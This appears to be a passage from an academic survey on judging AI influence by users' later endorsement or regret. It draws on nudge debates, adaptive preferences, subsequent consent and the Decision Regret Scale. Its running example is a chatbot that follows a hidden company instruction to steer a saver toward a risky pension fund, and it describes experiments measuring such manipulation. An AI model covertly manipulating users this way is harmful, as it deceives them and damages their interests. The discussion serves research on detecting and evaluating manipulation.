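Sugden replied in the same journal that Sunstein had no right to assume Thomas would stay content. In his view, Thomas has a context-dependent preference, one that changes with how someone presents the same options, and the doctor has supplied one of the contexts rather than a new preference. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly before surgery, reads a medical website that emphasises the risks. He may now wish he had refused. Neither his approval under the doctor's framing nor his regret under the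 website's can establish which framing was right for making the decision. To choose between them, Thaler and Sunstein would have to go back to what Thomas would want if he were free of error, and face all the problems of that idea.

Sunstein and Sugden both argue from an invented patient, Thomas, and each gives him the psychology that suits the argument, with Sunstein making him settled and Sugden making him fickle. Real people presumably include both kinds, and a researcher could tell them apart by showing them the opposite frame and asking again. Approval should count for more from someone who has read both accounts than from someone who has only heard the doctor. But the standard would still give no single answer in Mary's case if she went on preferring Bronze in one world and Gold in the other after reading everything about both.

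### How many people admit to a weak will?

Sunstein also challenged Sugden's guess that few people see themselves as lacking self-control. In what he called a preliminary test, he asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether they had any self-control issue. He first told them that many people believe they have one, "whether large or small", and gave eating, smoking, drinking and saving as examples. Of those who answered, 55% somewhat agreed that they did, 15% strongly agreed, 22% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

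Sugden made two complaints about the question's wording. The first was that agreeing was too easy, because one small weakness in any area of life was enough. The second was that the opening words were a nudge, much like the announcement about student drinking that helped Joan in Sunstein's own example. Even without these faults, the answers would not have shown which behaviour people had in mind. Someone might have agreed because she was ashamed of how little she had saved, while having no regrets about what she ate.

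Sugden was similarly cautious about interpreting the large majorities that support health nudges in Europe and the United States. People may think nudges are good for others and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback.

Sugden proposed counting how many people take up tools that are openly meant to restrain them. Some gambling websites have a "panic button" that lets customers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. He cited a news report that customers of a British firm with 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users. This has an advantage over a survey because people who press the button lose access to their accounts for a while, so they are unlikely to do it just to be agreeable. But the count probably misses many people with a problem, because pressing the button takes some self-control and customers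 have to know it exists. It's also not possible to tell from a weekly figure how many different people use the tool over a year. Sugden admitted that he had not explored the data, and he later described his scepticism about self-control problems as "perhaps too casual".

### Opportunities instead of preferences

If people's preferences depend on context, an economist needs some other way to decide what is in their interest. Sugden offered one in his 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*. Under his opportunity criterion, a change is good for a person if she keeps all the options she had and gains more. If a cafeteria that serves cake adds fruit to its menu, the change is good for Joe whichever he eats, and the economist doesn't have to work out which he really prefers.

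Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021), explains the idea with a pension. A 30-year-old can tell that a larger pension would be better for her than a smaller one without knowing whether, at 80, she will want to spend it on a world cruise, dementia care, a house for her children or finding homes for stray dogs. Sugden is addressing citizens who are deciding what rules to live under, rather than a planner who wants to maximise their welfare. He thinks that citizens who know their preferences will shift have good reason to want more options.

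The criterion is little help in Ana's case. She could have had either fund at the same price before and after her conversation, so the chatbot seems to have taken no opportunity from her, yet most people would think that something had gone wrong. Sugden leaves room for rules that protect people from their own mistakes, if they acknowledge those mistakes. For example, most customers will admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, and they can reasonably approve of a regulator that makes companies highlight the important clauses. By the same reasoning, people who admit that they couldn't detect a chatbot's hidden instructions might approve of a rule requiring companies to disclose them. They would be judging the rule in advance, so their judgement wouldn't depend on how Ana later felt about her fund.

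Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *The limits of opportunity-only*, object that a list of options leaves out context and the person's agency, including her ability to find her way among the options. In one of their examples, a hypermarket opens in a small German town. It gives residents more choice, but it may also change what they want in ways they would not have welcomed. Sugden replies that a sense of agency, like health, is one of the many things people can pursue with their opportunities. He concedes that he had said little about residents who foresee the temptation and would rather not face it. He had not considered that some residents' new habits might spread to others and weaken their sense of agency.

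In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) argues that Sugden gave up on ranking options too soon. She agrees with him that people don't have a hidden, consistent set of preferences, but she thinks they do have more basic desires, for health, pleasure or money, which they combine into a preference when they have to choose. She defends a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. An economist using it sets aside any choice that a person made because they clearly misunderstood their options. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better for the person only if they never pick the other when both are available. If their choice between the two changes with the context, the economist concludes that neither is definitely better for them. The method therefore does not treat Joe's changing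 lunch as a mistake. It also doesn't require an inner rational agent, since the economist never has to work out what an error-free Joe would have picked.

Sugden answers that people's basic desires may be just as changeable as their choices. Joe may care more about his health whenever something reminds him of it. That is plausible, but it seems to limit Thoma's method more than it refutes it. If Joe's desires vary a lot, the economist will more often have to say that neither of two options is definitely better for him.

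### A debriefing is also a context

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thought some latent preferences are easy to identify. In his example, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, which Hausman took as evidence that health matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, respond by describing Joe in two places. In front of the mirror, looking at his waistline and not hungry, he regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he is hungry and thinks life should have room for small pleasures. If he found he had brought too little money for the cake, he would regret having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which is his true self wouldn't help, because his answer could depend on where he was when asked.

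A debriefing resembles the mirror in this respect. When the researcher asks for Ana's verdict, he has just told her about the secret instruction, so she is thinking mainly about the chatbot's dishonesty. She might answer differently on a day when she had been working out how much money she will need at 80. The form of the question could also affect her answer. Infante and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Ana could likewise choose to keep the risky fund but put a higher price on the safe one.

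Other parts of the critique apply less easily to the researcher. He is asking the real Ana, so he needs no theory about an error-free Ana as long as he accepts her answer. He does need such a theory if he dismisses her endorsement because he thinks the chatbot must still be influencing her, or her regret because he thinks she is merely annoyed. He would then be deciding for himself what counts as her error, which is what Sugden accuses Thaler and Sunstein of doing.

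A debriefing can also correct false beliefs, which the mirror does not do for Joe. Sugden considers a false belief in an example from Bernheim. Norma chooses a yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked inside, she would have taken the red box of apples. Sugden grants that there may be no objection to concluding that the red box is better for her. Ana likewise believed, wrongly, that the chatbot was impartial. That belief is false in every context, so her verdict after learning the truth deserves more weight than her earlier satisfaction.

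However, facts about money have to be presented in some form. In another of Sugden's examples, a researcher can describe the same investment by its annual return or by its final value. Earning 7% a year for ten years turns $1,000 into $1,967, but people who don't understand compound interest may value the investment differently depending on which figure they see. Sugden compares the two descriptions to two equally correct languages. The researcher who tells Ana about the risky fund's bad years has a similar choice. He can say that it once lost a third of its value, or that it had recovered four years later. Both could be accurate, and she might regret her decision after hearing one and endorse it after hearing the other.

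The lesson of Jane's questionnaire also applies to Ana, but Ana, unlike Jane, can blame a chatbot for her choice. If the researcher asks whether she chose badly, she may defend her choice to avoid admitting a mistake, which would make the chatbot look less harmful than it was. If he asks whether the chatbot misled her, she can disown the choice without embarrassment, and may blame the chatbot for a decision she would have made anyway. It is therefore hard to know in advance whether her pride will lead her to understate or overstate the harm.

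Researchers could test how much presentation matters by randomly assigning participants to different accurate debriefings, some describing the losses first and others the recovery first. If similar shares of participants endorsed their choice under every version, the overall result would not depend on presentation. If the shares differed widely, some people's judgments would depend on which version they heard, and the standard would give no single answer about whether the chatbot had harmed them. Researchers could not tell who those people were, because each participant can learn of the deception for the first time from only one version.

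## Whose judgement counts, the person's before the influence or after it?

Ana's verdict on her pension fund may depend on whether a researcher asks her before or after a chatbot has influenced her. Suppose she first rates a safe fund 6 and a risky fund 4, based on how much she values each. Her chatbot then steers her to the risky fund, and she comes to rate it 7 and the safe fund 3. If a rival company's chatbot had steered her to the safe fund just as skilfully, she would have come to rate the safe fund 7 and the risky fund 3. She gives the later ratings after a full debriefing, so she knows what the chatbot did and has no false beliefs about either fund.

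| When Ana rates the funds | Safe fund | Risky fund |
|---|---|---|
| Before any steering | 6 | 4 |
| After steering to the risky fund | 3 | 7 |
| After steering to the safe fund | 7 | 3 |

Whichever chatbot Ana talks to, she ends up preferring her own fund by four points. A researcher who asked her only afterwards would hear approval in both cases, and could not tell from that which chatbot had served her better. The researcher could decide from her earlier judgement, because she preferred the safe fund by two points before anyone tried to persuade her.

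But it would be a mistake to let the earlier self decide every time. Some people have no earlier preference to consult, like Thomas, the patient who goes along with whatever his doctor emphasises. Others have one and are glad to have lost it. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings puts him off. Jonathan now can't imagine why anyone would do it, although he would have opposed the warnings beforehand. Sunstein calls it a good question whether the standard refers to preferences before or after the nudge. (Jonathan also endangers other people on the road, so a government could defend the warnings without asking him at all.)

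### When the earlier self lacks experience

A person's earlier judgement about what she will like can be wrong. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, gives the example of one of its authors, who believed she would dislike celeriac until she tried it and liked it. Anyone who had nudged her towards celeriac would have gone against her judgement at the time, but that judgement was only a guess about a taste she had never experienced.

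Guesses like this can last a long time. In the paper's online experiment, participants chose among fictitious goods, and the researchers had fixed in advance how much each good was worth to them. Participants started with guesses and learned most of the true values by trying the goods. But they tried new goods less and less often, and never learned some of the values. People who are wrongly sure they dislike something have little reason to test the belief.

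John Stuart Mill usually defended people's right to judge their own interests, but he made an exception for people who try to settle their distant future irrevocably. He wrote that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgement holds only where that judgement rests on actual, and especially present, personal experience. In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin quotes the passage to show that Mill knew the limits of his own doctrine.

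Ana could be in the same position as the economist. Perhaps she rates the risky fund at 4 because she imagines lying awake whenever the market falls, though she has never owned an investment that could fall. If she holds the fund through a bad year and finds that she hardly thinks about it, her 7 rests on experience, and her later self is the better judge. But in an experiment that lasts a single session, the later Ana is perhaps half an hour older and has only a chatbot's description of the fund to go on, so she is no better placed than the earlier Ana to know what owning it is like.

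### Experiences that change what people value

Philosophers have concentrated on a harder case, in which the same experience both informs a person and changes what she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines such an experience as one that transforms her both epistemically and personally. This means that it teaches her what something is like, such as falling in love for the first time, when she could not have learned this any other way, and that it also changes her core preferences or life goals.

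The term "transformative experience" comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Vampires are immortal, fast and strong, but also undead monsters. All your friends and relatives have already converted, and they tell you that it is the best thing ever. Their testimony is sincere and based on experience, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it, because they now have the tastes of vampires. You would probably agree with them if you converted, but that would show only that vampires like being vampires.

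In a 2025 law article, Paul and Sunstein find that life-changing decisions raise the same problem for the standard as George's electricity tariff, since people might be happy with whichever option they chose. Assessing people's welfare might again settle the matter, but they acknowledge serious doubts about whether anyone can compare two very different lives on one scale. Appealing to what a person wants to want may not help, because these higher-order preferences can also differ before and after the decision, as Sebo and Paul point out in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021).

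Ana's change of mind is much smaller. She learns nothing from the chatbot about what it is like to hold a risky fund, and her life goals are probably the same as before. A chatbot that persuaded her to have a child or join a religious order would be much closer to Paul's examples. But the table at the start of this section has the same structure as the vampire case, since either later self would approve, so a few points of difference in a rating are enough to produce the problem.

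### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, works out the problem with numbers and proposes a solution. In a case he calls Happy Parent, a person without children is deciding whether to adopt. In another, Unhappy Parent, the person starts out keener on adopting but ends up much less satisfied with life. The numbers measure how much the person values each life at each time:

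| | Staying child-free | Being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Happy Parent, after not adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent, after not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Suppose a government nudges the first person into adopting. He will be delighted afterwards, so the nudge passes the standard if the government consults only his later self. Pettigrew thinks this is the wrong verdict. The government pushed him towards a goal he did not have, knowing that the push would give it to him.

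Pettigrew compares the mistake to reasoning that the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it". This reasoning works well enough for someone trying to go for a run, but he adapts one of Harman's examples to show how it can fail. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and would not wish for a different one. She will be glad she did it, but this is a terrible reason not to wait.

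A later self may also approve of a choice because she gets the benefits while her earlier self made the sacrifice. Pettigrew considers a worker who could raise her pension contribution from £140 a month to £200. Once retired, she will presumably be pleased with the extra money. If her later approval were enough to justify a nudge, it would be legitimate to nudge people into any sacrifice that benefited them later, however much they gave up when they were young.

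Requiring the person's approval both before and after the nudge would rule out the first case, because that person would object before adopting. But it would allow the nudge in Unhappy Parent, where the person prefers parenthood both before the decision, by 128 to 120, and afterwards, by 12 to 8. That nudge takes him from a life he would have valued at 120 to one he values at 12. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret.

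Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times. The self who is deciding acts for all of them, using a weighted average of the values they each place on a life. He supposes that the person before adopting gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self. For Happy Parent, adopting is then worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Staying child-free is worth 12, because he would value that life at 12 throughout. For Unhappy Parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and staying child-free is worth 120. On this proposal, a nudge is legitimate if the option it promotes has the higher weighted average both before and after the nudge. Happy Parent's nudge therefore passes after all, and Unhappy Parent's fails.

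The method also gives a definite answer about Ana. Without steering, she would have chosen the safe fund and still valued it at 6. If her earlier self has weight *w* and her later self has the rest, the risky fund is worth 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 3*w*. If the earlier Ana puts three quarters of the weight on herself, the risky fund is worth 4.75 and she rejects the steering. If the later Ana does the same, it is worth 6.25 and she approves. The steering then fails because both selves must approve it. But 7 − 3*w* is greater than 6 whenever *w* is below one third, so an earlier Ana who cared mostly about her future self would have accepted it.

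A lot therefore depends on the weights, and few people could state theirs. Pettigrew suggests looking for evidence in what people say and in their past choices. If someone insists before adopting that he doesn't recognise himself in the parent he would become, he probably gives that parent little weight. Many people have never settled their weights. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that they would have chosen weights that favour it. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' goals, which he compares to putting party propaganda in schools. His objection extends to any actor with very significant power over people's lives, and a company whose chatbot advises millions might well qualify.

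Another difficulty is that an influencer could turn an illegitimate influence into a legitimate one by making it stronger, because Pettigrew's averages include how much each self values a life but not how that self came to value it. The first parent's nudge passes because his later self is so enthusiastic. If Ana's chatbot had made her love the risky fund and rate it at 20, its value to the earlier Ana would have been ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 20 = 8, and the steering would also have passed.

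### The fox and the grapes

*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) examines how people come to value things. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted in this way to what a person can get. He criticizes the utilitarian view that a society should satisfy people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't harm him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

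In a preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton separates two objections to satisfying adaptive preferences. One is that people who adapted completely would be satisfied with anything, so their satisfaction could not guide anyone's decision. Ana's table is a small example. The other is that satisfying the fox's new preference doesn't seem good enough, because he would have been better off with the grapes even if he has made the best of things.

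Holton also points out that the fox in the fable is mistaken, because the grapes are not sour. If the fox had only stopped wanting grapes, he would not be mistaken, and telling him the truth about them would change nothing. The same distinction limits what a debriefing can do for Ana. If she likes the risky fund because she believes it has never had a bad year, the researcher can correct her and see whether she still likes it. But if the chatbot has left her with a new taste for growth, she has no false belief to correct, and she will still approve after the debriefing whether or not the influence was good for her.

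Some people deliberately change what they want. A Stoic or a Buddhist may try to want only what the world offers, and Holton sees nothing irrational in that. But the fox's desires change through a process he doesn't control, "behind his back", as Elster puts it. If Ana had decided to become less timid about money and asked a chatbot to help, her later approval would deserve more respect than it does when the company decided for her and hid it.

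Elster's idea fits Ana's case only loosely, because nobody took the safe fund away from her. It would fit better if the risky fund locked in her savings for ten years and she grew fond of it because she couldn't leave. If a researcher returned in the fifth year and she said she was content, the researcher would not know whether she liked the fund or had only got used to it.

### Can people consent afterwards?

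In the 1970s, philosophers asked a similar question about coercion. If someone forces you to do something for your own good and you later agree it was right, does your agreement justify the force? The question arises most naturally with children. Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a "wager" that the child will eventually see the restrictions were wise. He calls this future-oriented consent because it depends on what the child will come to welcome, not on what she welcomes now.

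Dworkin was much more careful about adults. He warned against claiming that a person's "real will" agrees with whoever is coercing him, and preferred agreements that people make, or would make, in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knows what the Sirens' singing will do to him. When he demands his freedom, the men may refuse even if he says he has changed his mind, because that is the change he wanted to guard against. His earlier judgement takes priority because he foresaw the influence and rejected it. Ana could not do this because the chatbot hid its instructions.

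Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, applied the idea of later consent to adults and made actual consent the basis for justifying paternalistic coercion. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes the forms this consent could take. A person could consent explicitly before or after the interference, or she could be disposed afterwards to consent when someone asked her or gave her a relevant piece of information. The last possibility resembles a research debriefing, though Carter was writing about well-meant coercion and not about chatbot influence meant to earn a fee.

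Van De Veer was not convinced that later consent could justify interference. If people have a right against interference until they give it up, he found it mysterious how they could give it up after someone had already violated it. He also objected that whether the interference was permissible would depend on luck, because the person might be struck by lightning before she had a chance to consent.

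Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that the objections apply equally to consent given in advance. A surgeon who relies on advance consent can also be unlucky, if someone has forged the patient's form. Chwang argues that we should use the same standard whether consent comes before or after, judging people either by what they could reasonably expect or by what actually happened. A patient can also keep changing her mind before an operation as well as after it, so everyone needs some way to decide which of her opinions counts most. One proposal, which he credits to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, is to follow the opinion she held when she was deciding most voluntarily.

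Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. In an example of Van De Veer's, thugs knock you out and stop you from boarding a plane that later explodes. You are glad it happened, but you don't consent to it, and you might still demand compensation. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means not minding what someone did, in the sense of giving up your complaint, and you can do that without being pleased. A student once cited an unpublished draft of his, and he gave permission afterwards, though he had no wish to see it cited.

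If Chwang is right, a researcher who asks Ana whether she is glad to own the risky fund learns nothing about her consent. The researcher would need to ask whether she minds what the chatbot did, or whether she wants the company to return its fee. Even then, her answer might not settle the matter. Chwang accepts that in sexual relations a person's refusal at the time typically outweighs consent given earlier or later. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that the rules of consent may differ between people's bodies and their property, and doubts that earlier or later consent can keep consent valid after someone has tried to withdraw it.

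### Approval that the influence produced

Anyone who lets later approval justify an intervention has to explain why approval produced by brainwashing doesn't count. Chwang imagines a mad scientist who interferes with passers-by and then brainwashes them into consenting to it. All of his victims approve, but nobody would take their approval seriously. This suggests that approval counts only if the intervention did not itself produce it.

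Under the filter, a researcher should disregard Ana's approval in both cases, because each chatbot produced the preference that made her approve of its work. That leaves the ratings she gave before any steering, when she preferred the safe fund, so her own judgement doesn't support steering her to the risky one. The filter also deals with the problem that enthusiasm caused for Pettigrew's averages, since a rating of 20 would help the company no more than a 7 if the chatbot had produced both.

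The filter is harder to apply to a real person, because someone has to know what she would have thought without the steering. Ana might have come to approve of the risky fund anyway after reading a balanced guide to pensions. A researcher could estimate how often this happens by giving a comparable group of savers a neutral chatbot. If the same proportion of them approved of the risky fund as among the steered savers, the researcher could conclude that the steering had not produced much approval. But Ana could still be one of the people whose view the steering changed, because the comparison only measures its effect on the group as a whole.

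A more serious problem is that the filter excludes too much. An eight-year-old girl hates her reading lessons and would stop them if she could. At 30 she is very glad that her teachers made her continue. Her schooling produced that approval, because without it she would not know what books are like and might not care. Nearly every educated adult is in her position, and so is nearly everyone whose parents raised them successfully. If the filter disqualifies them all, hardly anyone is left to judge whether their education was good for them.

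One response is that school lessons can be justified whether or not the woman of 30 endorses them. Dworkin mentions an argument for compulsory education that appeals to goods any person would want, whatever else she wanted from life. Literacy is plausibly one of them, as is health. The argument is less useful for pension funds, because there is no reason to think that everyone would want the riskier fund.

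Chwang prefers to repair the filter by distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate ways of causing approval. In his view, brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses the person's rational faculties. A man you pull back from an unsafe bridge is alive to approve only because you intervened, but he still uses his own reason to decide whether he minds. Chwang admits that he leaves the exact boundary vague. He also recognizes that some cases don't involve a change of mind. Children raised in a cult may never have had an earlier opinion to replace, and neither may children in an ordinary school, so comparing their earlier and later judgements can't distinguish indoctrination from schooling.

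With this repair, an outsider has to decide whether the influence worked through the person's reason, and Ana's verdict would count only after the outsider had approved of how she reached it. This brings back the process standard, which researchers wanted to avoid by asking Ana.

Pettigrew discusses a test that would leave the decision with Ana. Some liberals, including Dworkin in his later work, hold that people are autonomous if they endorse their goals after reflecting on them and on how they formed them. A woman who learns how her school chose its books will probably still be glad that she can read. Ana might lose her taste for growth once she knows why the chatbot encouraged it. But Pettigrew observes that someone the government had nudged into parenthood could also pass this test, since he might endorse both his new goals and their origin. Fully successful indoctrination would presumably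 make people approve of the indoctrination as well as the goals it gave them.

A person's approval of an influence is evidence that it was good only if they would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Many adults say that their schooling was bad for them, so when others praise theirs, their praise is some evidence that it was good. But if every pupil of a certain school praised it, including those who had learned nothing, their praise would be no evidence of its quality. Similarly, in the table, Ana approves after either steering, so her approval is as likely when the chatbot has served her badly as when it has served her well. A developer who wanted to cite users' approval would therefore have to show that the chatbot's bad advice usually drew disapproval.

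### Asking psychiatric patients

In *Mental Health and Law* (1975), the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called the "thank you" theory of compulsory treatment, which rested on a bet that patients who recovered would be grateful. He would have allowed such treatment only when a severe illness caused the patient great distress and led them to refuse an effective treatment that a reasonable person would have accepted.

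This is a difficult case for the filter because the treatment is supposed to change the patient's judgement, and if it works, it produces whatever approval follows. A strict filter would disregard the thanks of everyone who had recovered and count only the objections they made when they were ill. Yet a patient who was convinced that her doctors were poisoning her, and no longer is, seems a better judge now than she was then. But a patient who has spent weeks on a ward may have learned that agreeing with the doctors is the quickest way to be discharged.

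For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), Gardner, Lidz and colleagues interviewed more than 400 patients within two days of their admission to two American psychiatric hospitals, and about 270 of them again four to eight weeks after discharge. Of the patients who had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 52% later said that they had needed it. Only about 5% of those who had originally seen a need changed their minds. The patients' later judgements were therefore considerably more favourable, but the patients felt just as coerced as they had at the time. Stone's theory predicted that those who came to see a need for hospital would be grateful, but they generally were not.

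Researchers have asked patients different questions about compulsory admission, including whether it was necessary, whether it was justified and whether treatment helped. Katsakou and Priebe (2006) reviewed 18 studies of compulsory patients in *Outcomes of Involuntary Hospital Admission* and found that between 33% and 81% of patients, depending on the study, looked back on their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. That range is wide enough that someone could cite individual studies to show either that most patients come to approve or that most don't.

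In *Patients' Views and Readmissions 1 Year After Involuntary Hospitalisation*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2009) followed compulsory patients in England for a year. They had records for about 1,570 patients, interviewed half of them in the first week, and interviewed about half of those again a year later. Of the 396 interviewed at one year, 40% thought their original admission had been justified. Patients who had been more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to think so, which suggests that later approval depends partly on how the hospital treats people and not only on whether they needed to be there.

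The 40% figure is based on about a quarter of the patients. If none of the others thought their admission justified, the true share would be around 10%, and if all of them did, it would be around 85%. Neither extreme is likely, but there is no safe way to guess where the true share falls between them. Some patients may have refused the interview because they were angry about what had happened to them, and others because they had recovered and wanted to forget it.

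## How are regret and endorsement measured?

Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation measured AI influence in detail but didn't ask participants to judge that influence themselves. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The finance version was the one with the two funds. In the policy version, a chatbot argued for or against a policy, and in the health version, it promoted one of two invented food supplements.

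Participants gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. If someone was neutral or already leaned the chatbot's way, the researchers recorded whether she moved further in that direction. If she leaned the other way, they recorded whether she crossed the midpoint, so a move from 10 to 45 did not count. Participants then had two chances to act on their final position. They could first make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser. They could also give up part of a bonus to support a campaign, back the investment strategy they had chosen or get a few days' supply of the supplement.

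In finance and public policy, the chatbot beat one-sided information cards on most of these measures. It did worse in health, where a model that had only a covert goal strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did.

All of these measurements came before the debriefing. A participant who staked her bonus on the risky fund still believed she was testing an investment platform and had not been told the chatbot's goal. Her stake shows that she was convinced, but good advice would have convinced her too. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because it covers honest persuasion as well as manipulation. Some of the commitments are also ambiguous. Asking to see a financial adviser counts as acting on the strategy, but someone who had begun to doubt the chatbot might also ask, to get a second opinion.

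The study shows how far the chatbot influenced participants, but not whether they thought it had harmed them. After the debriefing, one steered participant might be delighted with her new strategy and another appalled, but their records would be identical. The debriefing included a video and a compulsory comprehension quiz, so participants were well placed to judge this by then, but the session ended without collecting their verdicts.

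Researchers can measure regret and endorsement from what people say or from what they do. In their paper on interactive evaluations, Ibrahim and colleagues list the same two sources for measuring any effect of AI on its users.

### The Decision Regret Scale

The most widely used questionnaire about regret over medical decisions has five statements. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues developed it in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (2003) because they found no validated measure of regret about healthcare decisions. They gave it to four groups of patients and compared the answers with measures of health, satisfaction, and uncertainty about the decision.

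PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions* gives the wording of the Decision Regret Scale's five statements, which people answer from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2022) explains the scoring. Agreement with the second and fourth statements expresses regret, while agreement with the others expresses satisfaction, so the researcher reverses the answers to the second and fourth (1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4, and so on). Averaging the five numbers, subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25 then gives a score from 0 (no regret) to 100.

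Suppose Ana fills in the scale a year after choosing the risky fund. The fund has done well, but she now knows about the chatbot's secret instruction. Luis, another hypothetical saver, read several independent guides before choosing a similar fund, which then collapsed.

| Statement | Ana's answer | Ana's points | Luis's answer | Luis's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
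| I regret the choice that was made | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| I would go for the same choice again | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| The decision was a wise one | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 17 | | 17 |

Ana and Luis each have 17 points, an average of 3.4, so each scores (3.4 − 1) × 25 = 60. But Ana thinks she chose foolishly and came to no harm, while Luis thinks he chose sensibly and was unlucky. A researcher who saw only their scores would conclude that they had the same complaint.

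The scoring instructions from PhenX Toolkit leave out the reversal and the averaging, so following them literally would give Ana 350 on a scale that stops at 100. It is also unclear what counts as a high score. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, a study of people who decide on behalf of patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness, treats any score above 25 as high. Someone who gives the second most favourable answer to every statement scores exactly 25, so changing one of those answers to neutral would put her in the high group. In an experiment on AI influence, it would be safer to compare the scores of steered and unsteered participants than to count how many people pass a threshold.

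The scale seems to work outside medicine, at least for imagined choices. Diotaiuti and colleagues had Italian students imagine everyday dilemmas, such as whether to watch a film or clean the house, and found that the scale's five items still measured a single thing. *Would I regret being different?* used the scale in a study of attitudes to AI, but its participants reported the regret they felt while imagining themselves as an employee in a story. Neither study shows how the scale performs on real decisions that an AI has influenced.

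It is also meant for a single, distinct decision and fits an ongoing process poorly, according to the PhenX Toolkit. Ana's choice of fund qualifies, but six months of asking a chatbot how to handle a difficult marriage would not. Another problem is that asking about regret can cause it. *Unexpected outcomes of measuring decision regret* (2022) reports that this happened to a patient in a study of breast cancer surgery.

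The scale's main limitation for research on AI influence is that none of its five statements mentions the influence. Sharma and colleagues' instructions for finding regret in transcripts were to count it only if the user connected it with something she had done because of the AI. The scale has no such condition, so Ana's score of 60 could include regret that has nothing to do with the chatbot. Researchers can't add a sixth statement about the chatbot, because the terms of use for the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* let them insert the particular decision but not otherwise change the wording. They have to ask about the chatbot separately.

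### Regret about the outcome, the option and the process

Ana and Luis get the same score because the scale combines different objects of regret. Connolly and Reb (2005), in *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions*, distinguish three. Outcome regret is about how things turned out, as when a patient regrets that her cancer has come back. Option regret is about the alternative she chose, such as surgery rather than radiotherapy. Process regret is about how she decided, for instance in a hurry and without enough information. Connolly and Reb think scales like Brehaut's need further development to reflect these differences.

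A researcher could ask Ana separately how much she regrets the performance of her savings, her choice of the risky fund, and the way she made that choice. She would probably report little regret about her savings and a lot about how she decided, while Luis would report the opposite.

Earlier research by Connolly and others suggests that people separate these feelings, at least when they think about someone else. Participants read about students who had a place in an excellent class and ended up in a mediocre one. They expected a student to feel considerable regret even if a computer had moved him without his input, and more regret if he had chosen to move, presumably because he would also blame himself.

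According to a theory that Connolly developed with the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg, how much people blame themselves depends on whether they can justify what they did. A debriefing could therefore lower Ana's process regret if she decides that anyone would have trusted a chatbot that called itself impartial, or raise it if she decides that she should never have trusted a company's chatbot with her pension.

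Sugden gave an example of process regret without a bad outcome. A man drives home drunk from a party, arrives safely and is later tortured by his decision to drive. Connolly and Reb doubt that he is typical, because considerable evidence indicates that people look for causes and criticise their choices mainly when something has gone wrong. If they are right, many users whose AI-influenced choices turned out well will report no regret simply because they have never thought about how they chose, though a debriefing makes them think about it.

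The timing of an experiment also limits which kinds of regret it can measure. Half an hour after Ana picks a fund, the fund has not had time to rise or fall, so she can regret her choice or her haste but not the result.

### Choosing the same again

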